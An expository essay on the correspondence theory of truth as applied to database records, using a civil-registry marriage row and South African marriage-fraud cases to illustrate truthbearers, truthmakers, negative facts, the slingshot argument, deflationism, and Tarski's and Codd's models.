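# The correspondence theory of truth in information systems: truthbearers, truthmakers and the link between claims and reality

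## What it means for a record to be true

According to the correspondence theory of truth, a claim is true when it matches the part of the world it is about, and false when it doesn't. Aristotle held that it is true to say of what is that it is, and Thomas Aquinas defined truth as the "equation of thing and intellect". Early modern philosophers generally thought the theory too obvious to need much discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*. It is now more contested. In a 2009 survey of faculty at 99 leading philosophy departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned toward correspondence. Another 24.8% preferred deflationary theories, on which calling "snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white.

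Databases, registers and files hold many claims, and people often ask whether those claims are true. Database theorists, data-quality researchers, people who write web standards and builders of computer ontologies (formal descriptions of the kinds of things that data are about) have all had to decide what it means for a claim to be true. A single record is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### One row in a civil registry

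A civil registry is a state's list of births, marriages and deaths. Suppose that its marriage table contains this row:

Married(Ana, Ben)

A row in a table can be true or false only because the table's definition turns it into a sentence. The disk holds only characters, perhaps two identity numbers and a code, and characters by themselves are neither true nor false. The definition fixes what each column stands for, so the row can be read as "Ana is married to Ben". The order of the values can also matter. Bertrand Russell observed in his chapter *Truth and Falsehood* (1912) that the judgement that Desdemona loves Cassio has the same parts as the judgement that Cassio loves Desdemona, in a different order. Swapping Ana and Ben does no harm because marriage runs both ways, but the same swap in a table of parents and children would turn a truth into a falsehood.

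The sentence expresses a proposition, which is the content that different sentences can share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* explains that an English speaker and a German speaker who both believe that the earth is round believe the same thing, though they would put it in different words. Likewise, a tax office may record Ana's marriage in a table with different columns from the registry's, and its row can express the same proposition as the registry's row.

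The same characters can also express different propositions. *Dyadic Truth* discusses a double agent whose report is true as sent to Moscow and false as sent to Washington. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* gives a more ordinary case. Smith in London and Ramirez in Madrid each believe that it is raining. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they must believe different propositions, one about London and one about Madrid. Married(Ana, Ben) leaves out the date in the same way. If the couple married in 2015 and divorced in 2022, the row is true as a claim about 2018 and false as a claim about today. The registry's designers have to supply the time, either in further columns or by a rule that every row concerns the present.

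Philosophers call anything that can be true or false a truthbearer. The term is deliberately neutral because they disagree about which truthbearers are basic. On one common account, propositions are basic, and a sentence is true or false only because of the proposition it expresses. A database row is then true if the sentence it encodes expresses a true proposition.

A record can express a proposition without anyone asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as "the act of claiming that something is the case". The American philosopher C. S. Peirce noted that people can affirm, deny, doubt, ask about or merely express the same proposition. So the characters Married(Ana, Ben) may appear in a test database, in an application that no official has approved yet, or in the condition of a rule such as "if Ana is married to Ben, Ben may inherit". Someone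 who asserts that rule does not assert that they are married, a point about "if" sentences that the logician Gottlob Frege emphasised. When a registrar enters the row in the live register, the state asserts that they are married. Old data is like the obsolete bottle label that the entry on assertion also mentions, because the words remain but nobody asserts them any more.

At the other end of the relation is the truthmaker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) introduces as "that in virtue of which something is true". For the row, the natural candidate is a fact, a way things are: Ana's being married to Ben. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory* describes the simplest facts in Russell's scheme as an object's having a quality or a relation's holding between objects, and the marriage seems to fit the second pattern. (Some philosophers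 doubt that the world contains facts at all.)

The word "makes" misleads people because it sounds causal. A clerk's typing causes the row to exist but does not make it true. Truths and truthmakers also don't have to pair off one to one. Ana's marriage to Ben makes it true that Ana has a spouse and also that Ben has one, while "someone in this town is married" has as many truthmakers as the town has marriages.

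### Two definitions, and what they do with falsehood

The encyclopedia's entry on correspondence takes two simple definitions as its models. In both, *x* stands for a truthbearer:

1. *x* is true if and only if *x* corresponds to some fact; *x* is false if and only if *x* does not correspond to any fact.
2. *x* is true if and only if *x* corresponds to some state of affairs that obtains; *x* is false if and only if *x* corresponds to some state of affairs that does not obtain.

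A state of affairs is a way things could be said to be, and it "obtains" if things actually are that way. Advocates of the second definition take a fact to be a state of affairs that obtains, so the two definitions agree about true rows.

The two definitions differ on false records. Suppose Ana and Ben never married. Under the first definition, the row recording their marriage is false because it corresponds to nothing in the world. Under the second, the row corresponds to a state of affairs, Ana's being married to Ben, that does not obtain. The second definition seems extravagant because it counts every marriage that never took place as part of reality.

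Russell wanted to avoid "objective falsehoods" of this kind, although he admitted that logic could not refute them. Othello falsely believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, so his belief can't be a relation to Desdemona's love for Cassio, because there is no such thing. Russell instead treated the belief as a relation between Othello and three separate items, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. The belief is true if loving relates Desdemona to Cassio in that order, and false otherwise. This proposal is attractive for the registry because a false row recording Ana and Ben as married needs only Ana, Ben and the relation of marriage, all of which exist. It doesn't need a marriage between them.

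The second definition still has advantages. The first, read literally, makes tables and dogs false, since they correspond to no fact. Restricting *x* to truthbearers would fix this, but some philosophers worry that nobody can define "truthbearer" without already using the notions of truth and falsehood. The second definition also makes it easier to say what a false row means, because its meaning can be the state of affairs it represents. If the meanings of rows were facts instead, false rows would have no meaning.

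The two definitions also differ in a way that could matter to a database designer. If the identity number in Ben's column belongs to nobody, the first definition makes the row false because it corresponds to no fact. The second allows the row to be neither true nor false because it picks out no state of affairs. A designer may well want to tell a broken reference from a wrong claim, since fixing the first means finding the right person, while fixing the second means deleting the marriage.

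### Meaning, truth and evidence

Practitioners often confuse three questions about a record: what it means, whether it is true, and whether anyone has good reason to believe it. Russell insisted on separating the question of what truth is from the question of which beliefs are true. He wrote that the belief that Charles I died in his bed is false, however vivid it is and however carefully someone arrived at it, because Charles died on the scaffold.

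The registry row can be true without good evidence or false despite strong evidence. Suppose a clerk means to enter a different couple but picks Ana and Ben from the list by mistake. Ana and Ben happened to marry that morning in another town, and their papers are still in the post. The row is true, but nobody has good reason to believe it, since the only document behind it concerns two other people. Now suppose an impostor with Ana's stolen identity document goes through a ceremony with Ben. The marriage officer completes the form correctly, witnesses sign it, and the clerk checks every field. The row is then about as well supported as a row can be, but it is false because Ana never married anyone.

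South Africa's population register has contained rows like the second one. In 2010 the minister of home affairs answered a parliamentary question about citizens whom the register listed as the spouses of strangers. Her written reply, in the National Assembly's *Question 1135* (2010), gave 6,769 reported cases between 2007 and April 2010, of which the department had expunged 3,983. Bogus employment agencies collected copies of identity documents from job seekers, and syndicates worked with corrupt officials and marriage officers. Some of the disputed rows were true, however, because according to the reply some people had agreed to marry a foreigner for money and later falsely claimed that the marriage had taken place without their knowledge.

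In a later case, a single number was used to answer all three questions. In June 2019 a new minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, said on radio that there had been 2,162 fraudulent marriages since April 2018. Africa Check's *Over 2,000 phoney marriages reported in South Africa* checked the figures with his department. The correct total was 2,132 complaints. The department had removed 1,160 marriages from its records as fakes and was still investigating 326. More than 600 others were marriages of convenience, in which both partners had consented, usually so that one of them could get a visa. South African law treats these as valid whatever the motive.

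So "fraudulent" had two meanings, and in one of them the register was right, because those couples were married. A complaint is evidence that a row is false, but it doesn't make the row false. Even the 1,160 is a count of official findings, which can be wrong in both directions, so it may differ from the number of false rows, which nobody had measured.

This matters to designers in practice because a system stores a claim in one place, copies it to others, and lets people and programs act on it far from anyone who knows Ana or Ben. DispatchLIVE's *Single women warned of bogus marriage scams* (2016) describes an elderly woman who could not claim her late daughter's pension fund because the register showed the daughter as married to a foreign national whom neither the family nor the department could trace. A clerk at a pension fund sees only the row in the register and cannot observe whether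 a wedding took place. The Citizen's *Mpumalanga woman's life in limbo after fake marriage to foreigner* reports that another woman learned of her supposed marriage while registering her child's birth. Such fraud was still being reported in April 2026, when the Cape Times' *Fraudulent marriage certificates residency permits sold for R500* (2026) described investigators' finding that a pastor had used a fraudulent letter of consent from a "wife" to apply for a residence permit, which the authorities then issued.

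### Where the theory meets trouble

When a record's category is unclear, nobody can judge whether the record corresponds to reality until someone has settled what the category covers. *Keynote address by Home Affairs Minister Dr Aaron Motsoaledi* describes a man married under Islamic law whose death certificate would show him as single, which would keep his wife from his estate. That entry would be true if "single" means "without a marriage that the state recognises" and false in the everyday sense, though the facts of the man's life are the same either way. The same problem can arise with customary marriages, of which the South African Government has counted 342,809 on the population register, 8,410 of them with two spouses and one with ten. The law defines such a marriage as one "negotiated, celebrated or concluded" under indigenous African customary law, so a registrar may have to ask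 which of those steps made a couple married.

Marriage is also a category that people create, which makes it unlike most of Russell's examples. Charles I died on the scaffold whatever anyone wrote afterwards. Ana's marriage to Ben is an institutional fact, meaning that it exists only because people collectively accept rules about who counts as married. Courts can even change such facts retroactively. A lawyer told Africa Check that when a court annuls a marriage, it declares "that the marriage never existed". Because officials' own acts and documents help settle what the facts are, it is harder to treat the world as something fixed that the register either matches or doesn't.

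The remaining difficulty is an old objection to the correspondence theory. Nobody can step outside their own thoughts to compare them with reality, the objection goes, so if truth were correspondence, nobody could know anything. The encyclopedia's entry gives a good reply, which is that a person needs a true belief and a justification for it to know something, but does not also need to establish that the belief corresponds to reality. Similarly, people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water was H2O.

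But that reply works only if the knower has some justification that connects the claim to the world, and a registry's software is badly placed to get one. It can compare Ana's row with a scanned certificate, an identity file or another agency's table, but these are all records too. Agreement among them is some evidence that the row is true. Russell called coherence an important test of truth, but denied that it could define truth, because an imaginative novelist might invent a past that fitted everything we know and had never happened. A competent forger can similarly make a false record agree with others by supplying a certificate, two signatures and a matching entry in the register.

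Some of the checking therefore has to happen outside the system. South Africans can look up their recorded marital status by text message, a service that the Western Cape Government advertises as a protection against fake marriages. A woman who uses it sees only what the register contains, but she knows whether she ever married. If she objects, the department files her objection as another record, and an official who has met neither her nor her supposed husband has to decide whether to believe it.

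## Facts and truthmakers in philosophy since 1905

Aristotle did not mention facts in his definition of truth. He hardly mentioned a relation between words and the world either, so both correspondence theorists and their deflationary opponents have claimed the definition as a precursor. He comes closer to the modern theory in the *Categories*, where a man's sitting underlies the statement "He is sitting". For most of the next two thousand years, philosophers explained truth in terms of objects and predicates, so that "Theaetetus sits" is true if the predicate applies to the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence points out that this account obviously does not cover sentences built with "if" or "or", which don't apply one predicate to one object.

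Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore replaced objects with facts. Russell was writing in these terms by 1905, and his 1912 formulation, that a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact, became the standard one. Both men had earlier held a view that left no room for correspondence. In 1901–02 Moore argued that a truth "differs in no respect from the reality" to which it supposedly corresponds. He thought propositions were made up of the things they are about. A true proposition about Ana would therefore contain Ana herself, and it is hard to see how it could differ from a fact. The correspondence theory therefore needs truthbearers distinct from facts, such as sentences, beliefs or propositions composed of concepts. A database row meets this requirement, since a row that records a marriage is clearly distinct from the marriage itself.

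### Correspondence as shared structure

If a true sentence corresponds to a fact, what kind of relation is that? Resemblance is the natural suggestion, but George Berkeley had objected that an idea can be like nothing but another idea, and the sentence "the cat is on the mat" has no fur. Some correspondence theorists reply that the resemblance is structural. On this view, called correspondence as isomorphism, the sentence and the fact have matching parts in matching places. For the sentence "Ana supervises Ben" the match looks like this:

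| In the sentence | In the fact |
|---|---|
| the name "Ana" | Ana |
| the verb "supervises" | the relation of supervising |
| the name "Ben" | Ben |
| "Ana" comes before the verb and "Ben" after it | Ana does the supervising and Ben receives it |

The last line is there because order matters, as it did for Desdemona and Cassio.

This makes correspondence less mysterious, or at least no more mysterious than meaning in general. The relation between the sentence and the fact comes from smaller relations, such as the one between the name "Ana" and Ana. Correspondence theorists still have to explain how a name gets attached to a person, but so does anyone who offers a theory of meaning.

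J. L. Austin, who also defended a correspondence theory, thought that philosophers who appealed to isomorphism were reading the structure of language into the world. He proposed that conventions link a whole statement to a state of affairs, without matching their parts. This makes it hard to explain how people understand sentences they have never met before. A speaker who understands "Ana supervises Ben" can work out what "Ben supervises Ana" means without learning a new convention, and isomorphism explains how.

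Isomorphism has difficulty with sentences that contain words like "or" and "not". If every word in a true sentence needs a counterpart in the world, then "Ana or Ben has the key" requires something for "or" to stand for, and "Ben is not on leave" requires something for "not". Few philosophers have wanted to believe that such things exist.

### Logical atomism

Russell, in lectures of 1918, and Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his *Tractatus* (1921), proposed to keep correspondence for the simplest sentences only. On their view, logical atomism, an atomic sentence such as "Ana supervises Ben" is true if and only if it corresponds to an atomic fact. Rules then fix the truth of sentences that contain logical words:

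- "not p" is true if and only if p is false;
- "p and q" is true if and only if p is true and q is true;
- "p or q" is true if and only if p is true or q is true.

Suppose that "Ana supervises Ben" is true and "Ben is on leave" is false. The first rule then makes "Ben is not on leave" true, and the second makes "Ana supervises Ben and Ben is not on leave" true. These truths require one atomic fact and the absence of another, but no objects called "and" or "not". The fact that Ana supervises Ben is also enough to make "Ana supervises Ben or Ben owns the firm" true. Russell warned his audience not to look in the world for an object called "or".

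Strictly speaking, this gives up the original definition, because some truths no longer have their own corresponding facts. It also doesn't cover some sentences. "If Ana had resigned, Ben would have replaced her" may be true, while "if Ana had resigned, the moon would have fallen" is false. Both have two false parts, so no rule based only on the truth of the parts can tell them apart.

Russell and Wittgenstein also disagreed with common sense about what the atomic facts are. They expected to find a simple fact corresponding to every logically simple sentence, and the search led Russell to momentary sense-data and Wittgenstein to simple objects that nobody has ever experienced.

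### From facts to truthmakers

Mulligan, Simons and Smith (1984), in *Truth-Makers*, tried to keep the rules of logical atomism without this metaphysics. They chose the word "truth-maker" because it was neutral, which let them ask whether truths need truth-makers before asking what truth-makers are. They were unhappy with how logicians had treated atomic sentences since Alfred Tarski's mathematical definition of truth. On the usual set-theoretic account, "Ben is paid" is true if and only if Ben belongs to the set of paid things. But that set just collects the things of which "is paid" is true, so the account doesn't explain what makes the sentence true.

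Their own candidates for truthmakers were "moments", a term they took from Edmund Husserl for things that cannot exist alone. A skid needs something that skids and a surface to skid on, and a smile needs a face. Other moments include headaches, collisions, knots and the whiteness of a particular cube. On this view, Socrates's death makes "Socrates died" true, and this cube's whiteness makes "this cube is white" true but does not make sentences about other cubes true.

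Mulligan and colleagues admitted that a theory of truthmakers would look like a linguistic trick if it merely turned verbs into nouns. Their best answer is a medical case in which Cyril has hepatitis A and hepatitis B at the same time. Either infection alone would have made "Cyril has viral hepatitis" true, so the sentence has at least two truthmakers, although it contains no hidden "or". People who used the term before doctors distinguished the varieties understood it perfectly well, but they didn't know everything about what made their sentences true. Finding truthmakers therefore often requires empirical research, and a hospital that stores one code for viral hepatitis can't tell from the code which infection a patient has.

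The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who credited his colleague C. B. Martin with the idea, used truthmakers to test other people's theories, including phenomenalism, the view that only sensory impressions exist. A phenomenalist will say of an unobserved rock on the dark side of the moon that if you went there, you would have a rock-like impression. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, Armstrong asks what makes that "if" sentence true. Most people would answer that the rock does, but a phenomenalist can appeal only to actual impressions.

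Armstrong's own truthmakers were states of affairs, his term for facts in the sense used here. He argued for them by elimination. Ben alone can't make "Ben is paid" true, because he might have existed and worked for nothing. The property of being paid can't either, because Ana might have had it and Ben not. Even Ben and the property together are not enough, since both might have existed with only Ana being paid. Armstrong concluded that the truthmaker must be a further item that joins the two, Ben's being paid.

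Truthmaking also has a direction that correspondence seems to lack. The ancient commentator Philoponus compared truth to the fit between a shoe and a foot, and if the shoe fits the foot, the foot fits the shoe. Correspondence looks symmetric in the same way. But Aristotle noticed that although a man exists if and only if the statement that he exists is true, the statement is true because the man exists, and he does not exist because the statement is true. Registrars rely on this asymmetry when they correct a row to suit the couple rather than the couple to suit the row. Since a symmetric relation can hardly be a kind of asymmetric one, truthmaking is probably not correspondence under another name. (There are odd cases. The proposition that there are propositions seems to make itself true, so some philosophers say only that truthmaking is not symmetric in general.)

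The two theories also have different aims. Correspondence theorists usually want to say what truth is, but truthmaker theorists can't easily use truthmaking to do this, because they explain truthmaking in terms of truth and the account would be circular.

### Necessitation and maximalism

Armstrong's argument about Ben depends on a condition that many truthmaker theorists accept, known as necessitation:

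T makes p true only if T exists and, necessarily, if T exists, then p is true.

According to Asay (2016), the necessitation condition is appealing because a truthmaker is supposed to account for a truth. If T could have existed while p was false, T alone does not seem to make p true. Armstrong argued this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthmakers objects that he assumed what he set out to prove, since only someone who already believes in necessitation will agree that T is not enough on its own. The objection seems right. Several philosophers, including John Heil and Hugh Mellor, have rejected the condition.

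Necessitation also works much better for propositions than for records. Ana's marriage to Ben guarantees the truth of the proposition that they are married. It does not guarantee the truth of the row Married(Ana, Ben), because the designers might have defined the table as a list of couples who want a divorce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the sentence "Socrates exists", which is true because of Socrates together with whatever gives the sentence its meaning. This was awkward for Armstrong, a naturalist who did not want to take abstract propositions seriously, because the truthbearers he preferred, such as particular beliefs and thoughts, could have meant something else.

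A further problem appears if necessitation is treated as enough for truthmaking. Anything at all necessitates "2 + 2 = 4", including the leftovers in a refrigerator, because that sentence can't be false whatever exists. Greg Restall showed that things then get much worse:

1. "Grass is green or grass is not green" can't be false, so an Antarctic ice floe makes it true.
2. Whatever makes an "or" sentence true does so by making one of its two parts true.
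3. So the ice floe makes "grass is green" true or makes "grass is not green" true.
4. Grass is green, so nothing makes "grass is not green" true. The ice floe must therefore make "grass is green" true.

The same steps work for any object and any truth, so every object would make every truth true. One can reject step 2, since perhaps something now makes it true that one horse or another will win a race without making it true of any particular horse. But the leftovers would still make arithmetic true. Most philosophers instead require a truthmaker to be relevant to the truth. Trenton Merricks holds that a truth must be about its truthmaker, and others say that the truth must hold *because* the truthmaker exists. "About" and "because" are hard to define, but the ice floe hardly seems relevant to truths about grass.

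Maximalism is the claim that every truth has a truthmaker. Armstrong conceded that he had no direct argument for it and treated it as a hypothesis to test. Peter Milne offered a counterexample, the sentence "This sentence has no truthmaker". If it had a truthmaker, it would be true, and then it would have none. So it has none, and is therefore true without a truthmaker. Many maximalists set this aside as a relative of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but they can't set aside ordinary negative and universal truths in the same way.

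### No unicorns, and all staff paid

If a firm employs only Ana, Ben and Carla, and pays each of them, then "All staff are paid" is true. The three payments don't necessitate this truth, although they look like its truthmaker, because the same payments could have taken place at a firm that also employed Dev and paid him nothing. Ruling Dev out requires the further claim that Ana, Ben and Carla are all the staff, which is itself universal. A payroll with three payment rows has the same gap, since it doesn't record that nobody else works there.

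Finding a truthmaker for "No unicorn exists" is harder still. Every animal that exists could have existed alongside a unicorn, so the existence of those animals doesn't necessitate that there are no unicorns. The rules of logical atomism don't supply a truthmaker either, because under them "not p" is true when p is false, and p is false when it corresponds to nothing.

Russell decided that there must be negative facts, and recalled that he "nearly produced a riot" when he suggested it at Harvard. He had considered a milder proposal from Raphael Demos, that kingfishers aren't yellow because they are blue and being blue excludes being yellow. But "nothing is both blue and yellow all over" is another negative truth, so it needs explaining too. A liquid may also be odourless without having any positive feature that excludes a smell. Negative facts avoid these difficulties, but they have the serious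 drawback that there would have to be an enormous number of them. There would be more about a single person than anyone could list.

Armstrong thought he could manage with one. He used the totality fact, in which a collection stands in a "totalling" relation to a property when it includes everything that has the property. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States stand in this relation to being a permanent member of the UN Security Council. If that fact exists, there can't be a sixth permanent member. Similarly, Ana, Ben and Carla total the firm's staff, and this fact, together with the facts that each of them is paid, necessitates that all staff are paid. Armstrong needed the largest totality fact, which covers every ordinary state of affairs, to make it true that there are no unicorns. No unicorn appears in any of these states of affairs and none is left out, so no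 unicorn exists.

George Molnar objected that "and that's all" is a negative claim, so totality facts are themselves negative facts. Armstrong agreed that totalling involves negation, but thought that he had reduced the number of negative facts and that nobody could eliminate negation altogether. Totality facts also lead to a regress. The first totality fact is itself a state of affairs, so a complete list of states of affairs must include it, which requires a second totality fact, and so on. Armstrong replied that the later ones follow automatically from the first and are "no addition of being". This reply is less convincing, because anything that exists adds to the number of things that exist, whether or not it follows from something else.

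Martin objected to using a single giant fact to account for the truth of negative claims. What makes it true that there is no oil in a car's engine seems different from what makes it true that there are no dodos left. He proposed local absences instead, which he regarded as states of particular parts of the world with their own effects. Mechanics talk this way when they say that a lack of oil ruined the engine. But one can explain the damage by the friction between metal parts and by what oil would have done had it been there, without treating the lack as something that exists.

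Another option is to give up a more basic assumption. Mellor once held that the three facts about Ana, Ben and Carla make it true that all staff are paid even though they don't necessitate it. (His own example used gold spheres less than a mile across.) Mulligan and colleagues kept necessitation and dropped maximalism, so that a negative sentence is true simply because the matching positive sentence has no truthmaker. Mark Jago has a good objection to this compromise. "Jo knows that Shamima doesn't have an aunt" is a positive truth about Jo, so it should have a truthmaker. But nobody can know a falsehood. If truthmakers necessitate, whatever makes this sentence true must also rule out the existence of an aunt, so the theory needs the suspicious kind of fact after all.

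David Lewis went further. He asked why anyone should look for an existing thing to explain why unicorns don't exist. "No unicorn exists" is true because it lacks a "false-maker", namely a unicorn. Lewis also believed that any two wholly distinct things can exist together. A truthmaker for "no unicorn exists" would break this principle, because it would have to be distinct from every unicorn and yet unable to coexist with one. So would Ben's being paid, if it is something distinct from Ben that can't exist without him. Lewis therefore replaced truthmaking with a weaker claim, that no two possible situations differ in what is true unless they also differ in what exists or in how those things are. In the situation where Dev works unpaid, "all staff are paid" is false, and the difference lies in Dev. No totality fact is needed. (Others describe Ben himself as a "weak" truthmaker, one that makes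 a sentence true through how he is rather than merely by existing.)

Martin objected that Lewis had explained nothing, because "there are no false-makers" is itself a negative truth. Lewis answered that "there is a cat" is true because there is a cat, which also explains nothing but is not flawed for that reason.

Of these positions, Lewis's seems to handle negative and universal truths best, since it doesn't posit special items that exist only to exclude others. Lewis claims that any difference in what is true requires a difference in how things are. The converse also holds, so his claim alone doesn't capture the idea that truth depends on how things are and not the other way round, which was the reason for talking about truthmakers.

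### Are facts only shadows of sentences?

P. F. Strawson and W. V. Quine objected more generally that when we say which fact corresponds to a sentence, we repeat the sentence. The fact that corresponds to "Ben is paid", for example, is "the fact that Ben is paid". Quine called facts fictions, "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence", which would mean that comparing a sentence with a fact is comparing the sentence with itself.

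How serious this complaint is depends on what a fact is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on facts distinguishes three popular views: a fact is a true truthbearer, a state of affairs that obtains, or an entity of its own kind in which objects have properties or stand in relations. The complaint succeeds against the first view. F. P. Ramsey gave a good reason to take that view of at least some talk of facts. Socrates' death took place in Athens and was caused by hemlock, but the fact that Socrates died did not take place anywhere.

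Defenders of facts reply that we can perceive some of them. Seeing that the cat is on the mat is different from seeing the cat, the mat or both. They also point to Armstrong's argument that Ben and the property of being paid are not enough to make it true that Ben is paid. Mulligan and colleagues seem to have a better reply. They accept Ramsey's distinction and make the death the truthmaker. Deaths, smiles and infections have places and causes. Susan can see Rupert's smile without recognising that the face is Rupert's, so what she sees is not a disguised version of the sentence "Rupert is smiling". If truthmakers were shadows of sentences, they should also have the same structure as the sentences, but Cyril's two infections make true a sentence that mentions only one disease.

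### The slingshot

Donald Davidson argued in 1969 that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one. Philosophers call arguments of this type slingshots. Davidson's version assumes that logically equivalent sentences can replace each other after "the fact that". It also assumes that two terms for the same thing can replace each other there, provided that swapping them in the sentence alone doesn't change whether it is true.

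Let p be "Ben is paid" and q be "snow is white", and suppose both are true. Consider the description "the x such that x is Diogenes and p". If p is true, it picks out Diogenes. If p is false, it picks out nobody. So the statement that this x is identical with the x such that x is Diogenes is true exactly when p is true, and Davidson's argument treats the two as logically equivalent. For some sentence *s*, the argument then runs as follows:

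1. *s* corresponds to the fact that p.
2. So *s* corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and p) = (the x such that x is Diogenes), by the first assumption.
3. So *s* corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and q) = (the x such that x is Diogenes), by the second assumption, because both descriptions pick out Diogenes.
4. So *s* corresponds to the fact that q, by the first assumption again.

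"Ben is paid" would therefore correspond to the fact that snow is white, and to every other fact. If an auditor asked which part of the world a row corresponds to, the answer would always be the whole world.

A correspondence theorist has little reason to accept either assumption. Step 2 assumes that sentences stand for the same fact if they must be true together, which one can deny because it brings Diogenes into a fact about Ben's wages. Step 3 treats a description as a name. Mulligan and Correia observe in *Supplement to Facts* that this step is much less plausible if descriptions don't refer in the way names do. Even if Socrates is John's favourite philosopher, a sentence about whoever is John's favourite doesn't seem to correspond to the same fact as one that names Socrates, if only because the first involves John.

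The slingshot argument rules out a careless theory of facts, one that doesn't specify when two facts are the same and allows any equivalent sentence to describe them. Restall's ice floe example raises a similar problem for truthmaker theorists. In both cases the defence is to insist that what a sentence corresponds to depends on its subject matter as well as the conditions under which it is true.

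### Does "true" add anything?

Deflationists think that the whole search for the right relation is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, they hold that the traditional theories share the assumption that truth has a nature for philosophers to discover. They take the claim that "snow is white" is true if and only if it corresponds to the fact that snow is white, and strike out the words "it corresponds to the fact that". What remains fits a pattern:

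"p" is true if and only if p.

Correspondence theorists reply that this pattern is not a theory of truth. The letter "p" is a blank, so the pattern makes no claim until someone fills it in, and then the claim is about only one sentence, whereas the correspondence definition covers every truthbearer. The definition also uses the phrase "some fact", not "the fact that snow is white", so it does not contain the words that the deflationist cuts.

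The word "true" is harder to drop when people talk about many records at once. If an auditor says "Ben's payroll row is true", she could have said "Ben is paid" instead. If she says "95 per cent of the payroll rows are true", she can't drop the word so easily, particularly if she doesn't know which rows are false. Deflationists agree that the word is useful here, and many would say that this is its purpose. They deny only that its usefulness reveals a deep property that all true rows share. Deflationists and their opponents therefore disagree about whether an account of truth has to explain such generalisations or can treat "true" as a convenient logical device, and neither side has an argument that should compel the other.

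Deflationism is a weaker objection to truthmakers than to the definition of truth as correspondence. Someone can accept that "Cyril has viral hepatitis" is true if and only if Cyril has viral hepatitis and still want to know which infection he has.

### What philosophers believe

The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 give some idea of how professional philosophers have received these arguments. The 2020 survey invited 7,685 philosophers, a much wider group than in 2009, and 1,785 completed it. Among those who answered the question about truth, 51.4% accepted or leaned toward correspondence, 24.5% a deflationary theory and 10.2% an epistemic theory, on which truth depends on something like justification or ideal inquiry. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

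The correspondence figure looks almost identical to the 50.8% of 2009, but the two numbers count different people in different ways. A fairer comparison uses similar departments in both years and counts only those who chose a single theory:

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 50.8% | 44.4% |
| Deflationary | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Epistemic | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Other | 17.5% | 26.4% |

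Correspondence lost support, but its named rivals didn't gain any. The "Other" category grew. It includes people who skipped the question, didn't know enough about it or endorsed several theories, and the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several. Among people who took part in both years, support for correspondence fell only slightly, from 48.1% to 46.3%, while support for deflationary theories fell from 29.4% to 24.6%.

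Neither survey asked about truthmakers, but in 2020 philosophers who favoured correspondence also tended to favour "heavyweight realism" about questions of what exists, with a correlation of 0.5. Excluding "other" answers, 36.8% of specialists in the philosophy of language favoured a deflationary view of truth, compared with 28.2% of their colleagues.

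## Truth in a database and truth in the world since the 1930s

Under the rules of logical atomism, the truth of a long sentence depends on the truth of shorter ones. "Everyone is paid" does not fit this pattern. Removing "everyone" leaves "*x* is paid", which is neither true nor false until somebody specifies who *x* is. Alfred Tarski solved the problem in 1933 with a definition of truth that doesn't mention facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, logicians today use a version based on one he published with Robert Vaught in 1956. This version also gives a clear picture of what a database contains.

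### Tarski's definition on a small scale

Take a language with two names, *a* and *b*, one predicate, "Paid", a variable *x*, and the words "not", "and" and "for all". The 1956 method defines truth for it in four steps:

1. Choose a domain, the set of things that the language is about. Here it contains Ana, Ben and Carla.
2. Choose an interpretation. Let *a* stand for Ana, *b* for Ben, and "Paid" for the set containing Ana and Ben. Carla has no name and is outside the set.
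3. Define satisfaction. An assignment gives *x* an object from the domain. It satisfies Paid(*x*) if that object is in the set, and Paid(*a*) if Ana is. It satisfies "F and G" if it satisfies both parts, and "not F" if it doesn't satisfy F. It satisfies "for all *x*, F" if F remains satisfied whichever object *x* receives.
4. Define truth. A sentence with no loose variables is true if every assignment satisfies it.

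Paid(*a*) and Paid(*b*) are both true, but "for all *x*, Paid(*x*)" is false because *x* can be Carla. Checking only the sentences that contain names would have given the wrong answer, which is one reason Tarski defined satisfaction before truth.

Logicians call a domain together with an interpretation a structure, or a model, and what the four steps define is truth in a model. A different choice at step 2 would have made different sentences true. In 1933, by contrast, Tarski worked mainly with languages whose words already had fixed meanings. He required a definition of truth to imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement like this one:

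"Paid(*a*)" is true if and only if Ana is paid.

Tarski called this requirement Convention T. The definition has to be in a second, stronger language, because a language that can fully describe its own truths produces the liar paradox.

Most philosophers regard Tarski's theory as a version of the correspondence theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. This reading is plausible because the truth of Paid(*a*) depends on whether Ana is in a certain set. But the theory does not explain how the word "Paid" came to mean being paid. Tarski excluded notions such as "denote" and "mean" from his definition and relied on a translation of each predicate instead. In the 1956 version, whoever describes the structure chooses what each symbol stands for. Mathematicians can reasonably do this, but a payroll office can't stipulate who has received their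 wages.

### Rows as sentences

In 1970 the computer scientist E. F. Codd proposed in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* that data should be stored as relations, which are sets of ordered lists of values. Users see each relation as a table and each list as a row. Codd set logical inference aside in the paper, but in a later book he described first-order predicate logic and the theory of relations as the model's two foundations.

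Later writers made the connection explicit. Darwen, in *What a Database Really Is*, told students at the Open University to see a database as a store of true propositions. The definition that lets people read a row as a sentence is, in logical terms, a predicate with gaps, such as "the salary of … is …". O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Relational Model* fills these gaps with the pair (Joe, 50K). Each row is then an atomic sentence, and the set of rows does the same job as the set containing Ana and Ben in the toy language. A query is a formula with a variable, and the answer is the list of values that satisfy the formula.

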